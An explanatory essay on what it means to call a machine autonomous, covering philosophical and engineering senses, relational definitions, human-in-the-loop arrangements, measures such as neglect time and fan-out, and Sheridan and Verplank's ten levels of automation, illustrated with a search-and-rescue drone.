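# Machine autonomy as a changing relationship between human and machine

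## What it means to call a machine autonomous

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it does part of a task without a person directing it at the time. The term is applied to robot vacuum cleaners, aircraft autopilots, driverless trains, missile-defence guns and, more recently, software that works through office tasks. There is no agreed test for when a machine counts as autonomous. Aviation regulators, weapons lawyers and computer scientists define the term differently, and their disagreements about such machines are partly about what the word means.

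### Two senses of the word

"Autonomy" joins the Greek words *autós* (self) and *nómos* (law), and philosophers still use it in roughly that sense, to describe a being that gives itself the rules it lives by. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, based morality on this idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called on the will to find its own guiding principles instead of taking them from political leaders, pastors or society. Later writers extended the idea from moral law to the rest of a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts their conditions for autonomy into competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which requires that the desires a person acts on be in some sense her own. An addicted smoker may meet both conditions in most of her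 life but not when she smokes.

Engineers set a lower standard for autonomy than philosophers do. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy*, a short guide from 2020, defines an autonomous machine as one that can sense its surroundings and act in them in pursuit of a goal, without real-time interaction with a human operator. Designers and operators supply the goal. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at an altitude someone else chose meets this standard. The engineering sense is, if anything, closer to what philosophers call freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes freedom as the ability to act without constraint, whereas autonomy concerns where the desires behind the act came from. Readers who take the engineering term in its philosophical sense will picture a machine with purposes of its own.

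Machines that adjust themselves seem to blur the distinction. Some radars raise or lower their own detection threshold as the background noise changes, so at any given moment the radar works by a rule that no person entered. The legal scholar Tim McFarland argues in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021) that the designers of such machines wrote the higher-level rule that generates the lower-level one, and that the machine's purpose stays as they fixed it. This argument is convincing for the radar but less so for a system trained on examples, because engineers convey its purpose only through those examples. McFarland concedes in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016) that real situations will always differ in some ways from the training set, which makes training prone to error.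 A trained system can therefore end up with a rule its designers would have rejected, but this is still a failure to pass on a goal and falls short of Kant's self-legislation.

### How the engineering sense took hold

The engineering sense of "autonomous" grew out of the practical problem of deciding which jobs to give to people and which to machines. After the Second World War, psychologists who worked on cockpits and air traffic control tried to solve it with lists. The best known, which Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up in the United States in 1951, set out what people and machines each do better. By the 1970s, computers could run a vehicle's controls unaided for a while. Thomas Sheridan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied what he called supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches and steps in, while a computer does the moment-to-moment work. His 1978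 report with William Verplank on remotely operated undersea vehicles included a ten-level scale of ways to divide work between a person and a computer.

Lawyers and campaigners joined the debate about autonomy in 2012. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on autonomy that July. On 19 November Human Rights Watch called for a ban on "killer robots", and two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. States discussed the subject under the UN's convention on conventional weapons in May 2014. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) complained in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that some were demanding a ban before anyone had agreed what it would cover. Most recently, the label "autonomous" has been applied to AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on large language models, that take a goal from a user and pursue it over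 many steps by searching the web, writing code or operating other software. Computer scientists had the concept long before this technology. In 1997 Stan Franklin and Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it, over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and they counted a thermostat among the simplest examples.

### Operator, function, mission, allocation

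A search-and-rescue drone with one operator might take off, search a stretch of open ground and then the edge of a forest, report a possible person and return.

The *operator* is the person who gives a machine its task, supervises it or can intervene while it runs. A *mission* is one execution of the task, from preparation to completion; here, it is the whole flight, including the planning beforehand. A *function* is one kind of work within the task, such as steering, choosing a route or identifying an object in the camera image. The *allocation* is which functions the human performs, which the machine performs and which they share at a given moment. Over open ground, the drone might steer itself along a search pattern while the operator studies the camera image, but near the trees she might want to take back the steering.

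Describing autonomy function by function is clearer than calling a whole machine autonomous. The University of Queensland guide uses the example of an ordinary aircraft. A simple autopilot holds course and altitude, a better one plots a route around obstacles, and some systems can land the aircraft on instruments, but people still load, refuel and maintain it. Someone who calls this aircraft autonomous is treating a few functions as critical without mentioning the rest.

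### Sensing, deciding and acting

Roboticists describe a machine's operation as a repeating cycle. A sensor takes a measurement. A program or mechanism compares the measurement with a goal and selects an action, and a motor, valve or other device carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, the sensor registers the change, and the cycle begins again. In McFarland's 2016 article, "deciding" means that an action starts from the computer's programming and not from an operator's command. The word doesn't imply anything like human thought. Military writers describe a similar cycle with four steps (observe, orient, decide, act). In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens also counted four steps, separating the analysis of information from the selection of a decision.

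James Watt's centrifugal governor, from about 1788, carries out the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting without a program. The steam engine spins a pair of weighted balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage attached to them partly closes the steam valve. The engine then gets less steam and slows, so the balls drop and the valve opens again. A single mechanism performs all three steps, and the shape of its linkage determines the response to every speed.

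In a thermostat the steps come apart. Let the error be the set temperature minus the measured temperature:

e = T(set) − T(room)

Suppose a simple thermostat is set to 20 degrees with a margin of half a degree. It switches the heating on when the room temperature falls below 19.5 degrees and off when it rises above 20.5. The householder chooses the setting, and the manufacturer chose the margin. The thermostat only compares the room temperature with these limits and switches the heating on or off.

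A firewall sits at the edge of a computer network, checks each piece of traffic against a list of requirements, and lets it through or blocks it. Most people who depend on a firewall never touch it and may not know they have one. It is thoroughly autonomous by the bare engineering definition, but as McFarland points out, hardly anyone calls governors, thermostats or ordinary firewalls autonomous, and regulators take no interest in them as autonomous systems.

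A person can intervene before the cycle starts and at each step of it. The drone's operator exercises *advance control*, meaning control before the machine runs, when she marks the search area on a map and sets a minimum height. During the flight, she can take part in sensing by watching the camera image, in deciding by confirming or rejecting the drone's guess that a warm shape is a person, and in acting by steering the drone herself.

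Three phrases describe the operator's position once the machine is running. She is "in the loop" if the machine does some work and then stops for her input, "on the loop" if it carries on by itself while she watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if she cannot intervene. CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank that published Scharre and Horowitz's paper, stresses that a machine with a human in the loop needs a positive action from her before it continues. The first two arrangements therefore differ most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is looking at another screen. If she is in the loop, the drone hovers over the warm shape and waits, but if she is on the loop, it descends for a closer look unless she stops it. She may be in the loop for identifying people and on the loop for steering during the same flight.

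### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Many authors sort machines into three classes. Automatic machines give a simple, fixed response to a stimulus, and automated machines follow longer sets of rules. Autonomous machines go beyond this, though authors disagree about how. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate the classes with thermostats. A mechanical thermostat is automatic, and a programmable one is automated. The Nest "learning thermostat", which adapts to its household, is autonomous if the word is reserved for behaviour that nobody could predict directly from the code. Scharre and Horowitz class self-driving cars as automated, but add that no clear boundaries separate the classes.

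Network security offers a similar progression. An intrusion prevention system ranks above a firewall because it judges whether activity looks malicious, reconfigures the firewall to block it and may repair the damage. The programs that competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, rank higher still. They searched software for weaknesses, wrote patches and attacks, and chose which opponents to attack, and no person could intervene. Even for these programs, the terminology is inconsistent. A survey that McFarland quotes describes them in a single sentence as "fully autonomous" systems that perform "automated" vulnerability detection.

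To draw a firm line between automated and autonomous machines, some writers look for an ability to adapt to changing circumstances, others for a certain level of complexity in the machine, its task or its surroundings, and others for independence from the operator. McFarland, who does not believe in a firm line, observes that people tend to call a machine "autonomous" when they cannot foresee the exact steps it will take to complete its task. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist writing in the same volume, replies that this would cover most nontrivial automated systems, because nearly all of them contain bugs and nobody can predict all the data they will receive. Tammet seems right, though the objection tells more against using foreseeability as a boundary than against McFarland's account of how people talk.

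Distinctions between automatic and autonomous machines also differ because they serve different purposes. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has to decide what needs checking before it flies. Its *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) defines an automatic drone as one that follows a route set beforehand by its operator and needs a remote pilot to take over when something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone handles unforeseen emergencies by itself. EASA bars autonomous drones from its "open" category of flights because that category has no adequate means of verifying this ability. The EU's drone regulation, on EUR-Lex (2025), instead defines an operation as autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene.

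In the weapons debate, where the line between automated and autonomous is drawn determines which weapons a ban or rule would cover. Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Regulating the Next Generation of War Machines*, called the military drones of their day "merely 'automated'" and reserved "autonomous" for machines that could execute missions without guidance from an operator. Scharre and Horowitz argued that a definition which captures large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, since the worry is about future ones. That reasoning keeps the debate on future weapons, but it also pushes "autonomous" towards meaning "not yet built". Liivoja and Väljataga think the first highly autonomous weapon had arguably arrived by 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that manipulated systems at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant without real-time instructions from its makers.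 A post on the legal website Just Security questions whether anyone can reliably sort weapons by complexity, and whether complexity is the distinction that matters most.

The tests classify the search-and-rescue drone differently. Suppose it flies its whole search unaided and steers around a tree that was missing from its map, while the operator watches, ready to press the stop button. Under the EU regulation, this is not an autonomous operation, because she can intervene. Under EASA's explanation, it depends on whether the drone could also handle an engine failure or a sudden storm without her. On the complexity scale, the drone is automated if it follows rules that a programmer wrote, and perhaps autonomous if it learned how to search. Marra and McNeil would probably call it autonomous, since it carries out its mission without her guidance. If the rescue team flew the same drone with no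 means of intervening, the operation would become autonomous under the regulation, even though the drone's sensors and flight software had not changed.

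## Why autonomy cannot be defined for the machine alone

Under the EU's drone regulation, the same drone can count as autonomous on one flight and not on another. Some engineers and lawyers think the word should always be used this way, because autonomy describes a machine's relationship to the people and things around it. On their view, nobody could tell how autonomous a machine is by taking it apart.

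### The argument in outline

1. Whatever is autonomous is autonomous from someone or something, and about some matter.
2. People can direct a machine closely on one day and leave the same machine alone on the next.
3. The machine is less autonomous from its operator on the day she directs it closely.
4. A list of its technical features (sensors, motors, processor, software) would be identical on both days.
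5. Therefore such a list does not fix how autonomous the machine is.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would deny that operators treat the same machine differently from day to day. Most of the disagreement about the relational view is over the claim that close direction makes a machine less autonomous. A sceptic could answer that the machine is equally autonomous however closely it is directed, and that close direction only prevents it from showing its autonomy, much as a car in a traffic jam keeps its top speed. On that view autonomy is a capacity, and an engineer might well be able to determine it from a list of the machine's features.

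The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advises the Pentagon to stop viewing autonomy as an "intrinsic property" of an unmanned vehicle and to consider how people and machines work together. Yet the report also defines autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that allows a particular action of a system to be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. This definition seems to conflict with the advice, since a capability could be a property of the vehicle alone.

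The Board avoids contradicting itself by attributing the capability to the "larger human-machine system", and by counting a capability as autonomous when people delegate it to the machine. This definition covers a program that might plan routes better than any human planner without seeming to take any initiative. It also covers a program that might reroute signals around a fault on its own initiative without finding the best solution, because people have delegated the task to the machine in both cases.

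The task force's reasons were practical. It had watched the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions and on numbered levels of autonomy, which it also wanted to drop. It thought that people who treated autonomy as a "widget" ended up with brittle machines that needed extra staff to make up for their limitations. This is a good reason to design the vehicle and the operator's job together, but it is weaker evidence about what autonomy is. Autonomy could still be an intrinsic property of the vehicle, even if buyers misunderstand it.

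### Autonomous from whom, about what

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi had argued to computer scientists much earlier that autonomy is relational. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguished between autonomy from the environment, whose stimuli might otherwise dictate an agent's behaviour, and autonomy from other agents. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) treated autonomy as relative to a particular goal and to the resources the agent needs for it. An agent that is not autonomous from others in these respects depends on them.

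Drawing on this work, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, give a compact schema:

X is autonomous with respect to Z about goal G.

X is the machine, Z is anyone or anything that might influence it, and G is what the machine is supposed to achieve. For example, X could be the rescue drone on a flight where it steers itself but waits for the operator to confirm each possible sighting of a person.

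| With respect to (Z) | About (G) | Is the drone autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Following the search pattern | Yes, it steers without her commands |
| The operator | Deciding whether a warm shape is a person | No, it hovers until she answers |
| The operator | Choosing the area to search | No, she marked the area on a map |
| The wind | Holding its course | Yes, up to the strength its motors can correct |
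| Navigation satellites | Knowing its position | No, it loses its way without their signal |

All five answers are true of the same drone at the same moment, so "Is the drone autonomous?" has no single answer until we specify Z and G. The answers can also change separately. If the operator allows the drone to report people without her confirmation, it becomes autonomous from her with respect to identification, but the other four rows don't change.

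For a vehicle under a human operator, Mercier and colleagues narrow autonomy to the vehicle's ability to act alone and need little supervision. They treat "pure autonomy" as a special case of the relationship between operator and vehicle, in which neither uses that relationship. They planned to test their ideas on a small ground vehicle that looks for fires around a factory, in partly unmapped terrain that the operator cannot see. The vehicle must be able to continue alone because the radio link may fail, but the operator must also be free to step in at any stage. Whenever the link fails, the vehicle goes from supervised to unsupervised while running the same software.

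The schema alone counts too many things as autonomous. A drone lying in its box with a flat battery would qualify, because it receives no direction from the operator. To exclude it, we have to add the condition that X can achieve G, which depends on the machine's features. Castelfranchi's 1995 paper allows for this by examining which features of an agent's architecture determine its autonomy. So the relational argument can show only that technical features are not enough to define autonomy, not that they are irrelevant.

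### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to do a task without help, from *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside direction while doing the task. A machine can be highly self-sufficient but have little self-directedness, or the reverse. French speakers use *autonome* in the first sense to describe a person who can live independently, while the term "autonomous region" is closer to the second.

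Designers usually want to increase a machine's abilities and its freedom together, since a machine that needs constant help and constant direction is a burden on its operator. A mismatch between the two leads to *under-reliance*, where an operator or a policy prevents the machine from doing what it could do competently, or *over-trust*, where people give it more freedom than its abilities justify. The drone's operator over-trusts it if, after an hour of faultless flying over open ground, she lets it search the forest edge unwatched when it cannot cope with branches.

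Bradshaw and colleagues use NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. A failure on Mars would have been very costly, and NASA did not fully trust the rovers' more advanced abilities, so a large team of engineers managed them in detail. The case fits the relational argument because a list of the rovers' features would have shown what they could do alone, but not how much of it NASA's policy let them do.

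It is less clear whether NASA made a mistake, although the term "under-reliance" suggests that it did. Engineers cannot be sure how a rover will perform by itself until they let it try. If they estimated a one in a hundred chance of losing it on an unsupervised drive, the rover would very probably have managed, but directing it by hand could still have been sensible because nobody could retrieve it.

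Even when a highly capable machine has freedom to match its ability, people struggle to work with it if they can't tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish.

In the example of the car in the traffic jam, the capacity the sceptic has in mind is self-sufficiency, which a machine can keep even when it is closely directed. But Bradshaw and colleagues argue that self-sufficiency is always relative to a task and a situation. A home thermostat works well in a living room but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A Navy SEAL on a mission looks highly autonomous but depends heavily on his team, which in turn depends on the rest of the navy. A list of a machine's features therefore can't establish even its self-sufficiency unless the task and situation are also specified. The sceptic can still object that this makes self-sufficiency depend on the task and situation, not on a human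 operator.

### Definitions that start from the machine

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz base a definition of autonomy on that point in *Autonomy Reconsidered*. They divide earlier definitions into those that treat autonomy as a social notion and those that treat it as a capability, and they develop the second kind. In their view, a robot's algorithm, running on its hardware, determines its "absolute autonomy".

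Their measure needs a description of the surroundings and one of the robot:

E = ⟨S, I, G, F, τ⟩ and R = ⟨P, A⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, I the starting states, G the goal states, F the rule by which states change, and τ a time limit. P is the robot's hardware and A its algorithm. The *behaviour potential* BP(R) is the set of all courses of events that the algorithm can produce within the time limit. The *success potential* SP(R) contains only those that reach a goal state in time. The ratio of their sizes is called *fulfilment*:

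Fulfilment = |SP(R)| / |BP(R)|

A robot with a fulfilment of 1 always succeeds without help. A thermostat reaches 1 if it controls a powerful enough air conditioner and only has to keep a room cool. People hesitate over whether a thermostat is autonomous because it needs no help but has a tiny behaviour potential.

Goodrich and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated robot that had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one through narrow gaps. In one set of 50 runs, the robot moved in its intended direction only 40 per cent of the time and was allowed 40 steps. It never arrived, so fulfilment was 0. In another set, it moved as intended 90 per cent of the time, gave more weight to distant rewards when planning, and was allowed 60 steps. It arrived in all 50 runs. They also compared runs in which the robot had the same planning rule and the same chance of moving as intended, and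 only the time limit differed. Fulfilment was higher with the longer limit.

So this "absolute" measure depends on the goal, the surroundings and the deadline, all of which lie outside the machine. It does not depend on an operator, because nobody directs the simulated robot. Goodrich and colleagues say that a robot's level of autonomy rises when a human helps it, since it can then succeed in more cases. The measure covers self-sufficiency but not self-directedness, so a drone whose operator guides it past every tree would outrank the same drone flying alone. It seems strange to call the guided drone more autonomous, though the ranking is reasonable as a measure of what drone and operator can do together.

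According to Bradshaw and colleagues, Michael Luck and his co-authors were dissatisfied with relative definitions of autonomy and made the self-generation of goals its defining characteristic. But it is hard to decide which goals count. A drone ordered to search a valley may set itself the goal of looking behind a barn. If such subordinate goals are enough, ordinary route-planning software is autonomous too. If the goals must come from nobody else, the definition is the same as Kant's, and all the machines that engineers call autonomous fail to meet it.

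The relational schema can also accommodate Luck's proposal. Castelfranchi and Falcone list "goal autonomy" as one variety among several, and G can be the choice of a goal as easily as the choice of a route. If the drone picks its own search area, it is autonomous from its operator about that choice, though perhaps not from the programmers who made it favour places where lost walkers are often found. But the proposal does expose a weakness in the schema, which treats every G alike, whereas most people would be far more concerned about a machine that chose its own goals than about one that chose its own route.

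In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) argues that people use "autonomy" for three dimensions that vary independently: the command relationship between human and machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of function it performs. A land mine and a toaster both use simple mechanical switches and both run without a human once someone has set them, but they carry very different risks. If Scharre is right, defining autonomy as a relationship captures only one of the word's three meanings.

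The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the command relationship is the link between X and Z, and the function is G. Scharre himself says it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the function. Only complexity, which is a feature of the machine, falls outside the schema. It helps explain how a machine can operate without direction, but it doesn't measure how much independence people give it.

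Scharre's own survey of military vehicles supports this reading. In 2015, undersea vehicles could already carry out missions without direct human supervision, while ground vehicles could not quite navigate cluttered terrain without a communications link. Communications are poor under water, but there are so few obstacles that a machine needs less sophistication to operate on its own.

### Control exercised in advance

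McFarland appears on both sides of the dispute. In *Understanding Weapon Autonomy* (2020), he describes autonomy as a form of control over a machine, one that changes the connection between machine and operator without severing it. He makes the same claim in his chapter for Liivoja and Väljataga, but there he also calls autonomy "a property of a technological system", meaning its ability to perform an assigned task with less operator interaction than a manual system would require.

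The claim about control rests on how ordinary software works. A programmer writes an instruction such as "if X happens, do A; otherwise do B", and the computer later carries out whichever branch applies. The programmer has already made the choice, though the machine seems to an onlooker to be making it. McFarland imagines a cyber weapon that carries a description of a certain type of enemy database, scans a network and damages any system that matches. In his view, the developers selected the targets when they wrote the description, even though the weapon appears to select them.

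Planners and crews also control the machine in advance. McFarland uses the weapons lawyer William Boothby's account of an attack by an autonomous aircraft, in which people decide where and when the aircraft may search, which weapons it carries, and how closely an object must match before it counts as a target. The fuel they load also limits how long it can stay up. The Stuxnet worm needed even more preparation. Researchers at the security firm Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers may have spent six months on it. The developers would have needed the Iranian plant's control-system designs and a replica of its equipment for testing.

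These cases show that people shape what an autonomous machine does. Whether that amounts to control depends on how control is defined. McFarland suggests defining it as "the set of measures taken to determine the behaviour" of the software. Under this definition, a measure counts as control even if it fails, whereas in everyday speech a driver who brakes on ice and keeps sliding does not have the car under control. McFarland's definition suits a lawyer who wants to know what people did beforehand, but it is less useful to an operator trying to predict what the machine will do next.

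Autonomy can be called both a property and a relationship without contradiction. Some properties are relational, meaning that a thing has them partly because of something else. A key's ability to open a door depends on the key's shape, but it also depends on the lock. If someone changes the lock, the key loses that ability without itself changing. The Defense Science Board objected only to treating autonomy as an *intrinsic* property of a vehicle "in isolation", so McFarland can agree with the Board and still attribute autonomy to the system. His definition is explicitly relational, since it mentions a task, an operator and a manual system for comparison.

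This removes the contradiction but leaves an ambiguity. The drone still *requires* little interaction when its operator insists on steering, just as the key can open the door even while it hangs on a hook. The drone is then as autonomous as before by McFarland's definition, but less autonomous by the relational argument. McFarland defines autonomy by what a machine needs from its operator, which is a matter of self-sufficiency. The step that the sceptic disputed concerns what the machine gets from its operator, and it holds for self-directedness. Each side therefore has a point if "autonomy" is used for both self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

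### Systems whose rules nobody wrote

According to McFarland, autonomous software consists essentially of "human-written instructions", and "barring a major technological shift" future systems will work in the same way. Neural networks that learn from examples put this premise under strain. Such a network performs a calculation of the form

y = f(x; w)

Here x might be the drone's heat image, y a score for how likely it is that the image contains a person, and w a long list of numbers called weights. Engineers write f, the general form of the calculation, but they do not write the weights. A training program starts with more or less arbitrary weights, compares the network's answers with the correct ones for a large set of examples, and adjusts the weights over and over to reduce the error:

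w(new) = w(old) − η · ∇L(w(old))

L is the error, ∇L gives the direction in which it grows fastest, and η sets the size of each step. The final weights contain a rule for recognising people that nobody wrote, and people can't work out that rule simply by looking at the numbers.

McFarland's premise therefore holds for the code that trains and runs the network, but not for the part that determines whether a warm shape is a person. The developers of his hypothetical cyber weapon would have selected its targets in advance if they wrote down the signature of the database they were after. If they instead trained a network on examples of such databases, nobody would have written the condition a system must meet to be a target.

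McFarland extends his argument about self-adjusting radars to neural networks and to systems that keep learning in use, and concludes that the learning process "must be considered to represent the operator's intent". This goes too far as a description of what people intended, though it may be the right way for a court to assign the system's acts to someone. For example, a team may want its drone to learn what people look like from the air. If the training images include nobody in a foil blanket, the drone may learn to overlook such people, which the team never intended.

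The team still has a good deal of control in advance. It decides whether to use the drone, what to train it for, which examples to include and which tests the drone must pass. It can also put ordinary code around the network. For example, a hand-written routine can turn the drone back at the edge of the search area regardless of what the network computes, provided that the routine and the position signal work.

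Limits like this one fix the range of things the drone can do, but training weakens the developers' control over which of those things it does. They can in principle trace what a hand-written rule will do with any given image, but for a trained network they measure how often it was right on the test images and hope that images from the forest will be similar.

The best reply on McFarland's behalf is to give up the premise about human authorship, since the relational argument does not depend on it. Tammet, whose chapter follows McFarland's in Liivoja and Väljataga, considers the exact behaviour of machine-learning systems very hard or impossible to predict, but denies that they are typically self-governing in any meaningful sense. The argument requires only that people set the task, draw the limits and decide how closely to watch, which they also do for trained systems. Two drones with identical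 weights can work under different arrangements, one waiting for confirmation and the other reporting on its own, so the weights alone do not determine a drone's autonomy.

This reply preserves the claim that the relationship is not severed, but makes it a modest claim, because a relationship can last even when one side comes to have very little control over the other. When developers can only sample a network's behaviour, it is generous to call everything that training does "a form of control".

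Advance control over a trained system can also weaken over time. Tammet describes research on programs that learn from a human analyst which security alerts deserve attention. Their performance starts to fall significantly within a few months as network traffic and attack methods change, so people have to retrain them regularly. A system that keeps learning in use may stay up to date, but it becomes different from the version its developers tested. If the drone learnt from every shape its operator confirmed or rejected, by the end of a season she would have some of the advance control over its next flight.

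## How the degree of autonomy is assessed

In the relational schema, every question about the rescue drone had a yes or no answer. But a team deciding how many drones one person can fly, or whether next year's model is worth buying, needs to know how much the drone does without its operator. Engineers assess this *degree of autonomy* in two main ways. Some look at how often the machine needs a person, and others at how high-level the person's instructions can be. Higher-level instructions leave more for the machine to work out before it moves.

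Autonomy can be assessed by how rarely a machine needs its operator or by how high-level her instructions are, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose a drone has two settings. In the first, the operator enters forty waypoints with a height and speed for each, and the drone flies along them for forty minutes without needing her again. In the second, she marks a hillside and tells the drone to look for a walker in a red jacket. The drone plans its own route and chooses which spots to check again, but about every three minutes it finds something it can't classify and hovers until she answers. The drone needs her less often in the first setting, but her instructions are higher-level in the second, so the two measures rank the settings in opposite order.

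Someone planning staff rotas will care more about the first ranking, but it can mislead even there. If typing in the waypoints takes half an hour, the first setting may take more of the operator's time over the whole mission, because her work has only moved to the preparation.

In their survey of research on human-robot interaction, Goodrich and Schultz describe the length of time people can neglect a robot as a workable measure of autonomy for mobile robots. They add that it leaves out the intelligence a machine shows in conversation. A museum robot that talks to visitors all day would score close to zero, even though talking to people is its job and doesn't mean it needs help.

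### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The measure assumes a cycle in which performance rises while the operator attends to the robot and declines after she turns away, as her instructions run out or the surroundings change. She has to return when performance reaches the lowest level she will accept.

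Let NT be the neglect time and IT the interaction time, meaning how long she spends on the robot at each visit. The share of her attention that one robot takes up is then

Attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

The rest of her time, 1 − attention demand, is free. If she spends it on more robots of the same kind, the number she can run is the *fan-out*:

Fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IT + NT) / IT

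The figures below are made up for the rescue drone.

| | Open ground | Forest edge |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Interaction time | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Attention demand | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fan-out | 10 drones | 2.5 drones |

Over open ground, each drone needs one minute of the operator's attention and can then work alone for nine, so she can handle ten drones. At the forest edge, each drone needs two minutes of attention and can work alone for only three, so she can handle two drones, with one minute free in every five. With a third drone, a full round would take six minutes and leave each drone alone for four, which is longer than it can manage.

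Now suppose a mission consists of 60 minutes over open ground and 20 minutes at the forest edge. The average attention demand is

(60 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.4) / 80 = 0.175

which corresponds to a fan-out of about 5.7. This describes neither phase. An operator with five drones would be idle half the time over open ground, and if they all reached the trees together they would need twice as much attention as she has. Averaging the two fan-outs instead of the two demands gives 8.1 drones, which would be worse still. The average of 0.175 does have a use if the team staggers its launches so that usually only one drone is at the trees, because the operator's load then stays fairly even.

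Fan-out depends on the operator's equipment as well as on the robot. If a clearer camera display cut the interaction time at the forest edge from two minutes to one, attention demand would fall to 0.25 and fan-out would rise to 4, with no change to the drone. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats the operator's free time as depending on both the robot's autonomy and the design of the interface. Fan-out measures the combined performance of the machine, the interface and the person, while neglect time is closer to a measure of the machine.

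Interaction time is awkward to measure directly. An observer can see when the operator presses a button but not when she starts thinking about the drone. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, get around this by measuring the other two quantities, the number of robots a person can run and how long each stays active, and calculating the interaction effort from them. In its simplest form the calculation is

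Interaction time = activity time / fan-out

If each drone stays active for ten minutes per instruction and the operator can keep eight of them busy, she spends 1.25 minutes on each instruction, including the time she takes to remember where the drone was.

All these numbers also depend on what people decide is acceptable performance. A team that wants the drone to spot nineteen out of twenty walkers will report a shorter neglect time for the same model than a team content with fifteen. And people may still attend to a machine sooner than its long neglect time requires, as they did with NASA's early Mars rovers.

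The fan-out formula gives an upper limit on the number of drones one operator can handle. The actual number can be lower because two drones may need the operator at once, and one then has to wait. Crandall and Cummings (2007), who study how one person supervises several robots, assume that the robots are identical and perform independent tasks. Drones that divide a valley between them are not independent, because when one falls behind, the operator has to reassign part of its area to the others. This work isn't part of any single drone's interaction time.

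### Independence, mission and surroundings

The drone's attention demand quadrupled at the forest edge because the search became harder. Comparing two manufacturers' drones by neglect time would therefore be unfair if one had flown over a meadow and the other through trees. A working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to deal with this in the 2000s with a framework called ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. It has three axes:

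- *Human independence* covers how often and for how long people have to interact with the machine, and how much work this gives them.
- *Mission complexity* covers the number and variety of subtasks, the decisions they involve and any coordination with other machines.
- *Environmental difficulty* covers terrain, obstacles, weather and radio reception.

An assessor reads the first axis, human independence, against the other two. Free time can serve as a rough measure of human independence, so the rescue drone scores 0.9 over open ground and 0.6 at the forest edge. At the forest edge it still does more than half of a harder job unaided, although the first axis alone would make it seem to have lost autonomy. Mission complexity also reintroduces part of the second approach, because a machine that can take on a complicated mission usually needs less detailed instructions.

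Buyers usually want a single number, and the working group itself sketched a summary scale from 0 to 10. Any such number depends on how the axes are weighted. Suppose drone A scores 0.9 for independence, 0.2 for mission complexity and 0.1 for environmental difficulty, while drone B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 0.63 to 0.40. If independence counts for 80 per cent and the other axes for 10 per cent each, A scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.61. The weights decide the ranking in this example, and the assessor cannot determine the right weights by examining the drones. ALFUS is therefore more informative when the three scores are reported separately.

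### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

A *level of automation* is a numbered step on a scale that describes who decides and who acts. Most later scales, including recent ones for AI agents, derive from the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table applies the scale to a single decision about what to do when the rescue drone's camera picks up a warm shape.

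| Level | The computer's part | The drone and the warm shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator studies the image and flies the drone herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists descending, circling, taking a photograph and flying on |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists descending and circling |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends descending |
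| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The drone descends once she presses "yes" |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto | The drone descends after ten seconds unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The drone descends and reports that it has done so |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | She finds out if she checks the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The drone reports only descents that its program ranks as important |
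| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The drone descends, and she has no say and gets no report |

The scale is easy to grasp, but its steps measure different things. From Level 2 to Level 4, the drone offers the operator fewer options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if she does nothing, the difference between being in the loop and on the loop. From Level 7 to Level 9, the drone acts the same way, and only what she hears about it afterwards changes. The levels therefore have no common unit, and the single step from 5 to 6 may matter more to a lost walker, or for the operator's legal liability, than all the steps from 7 to 9.

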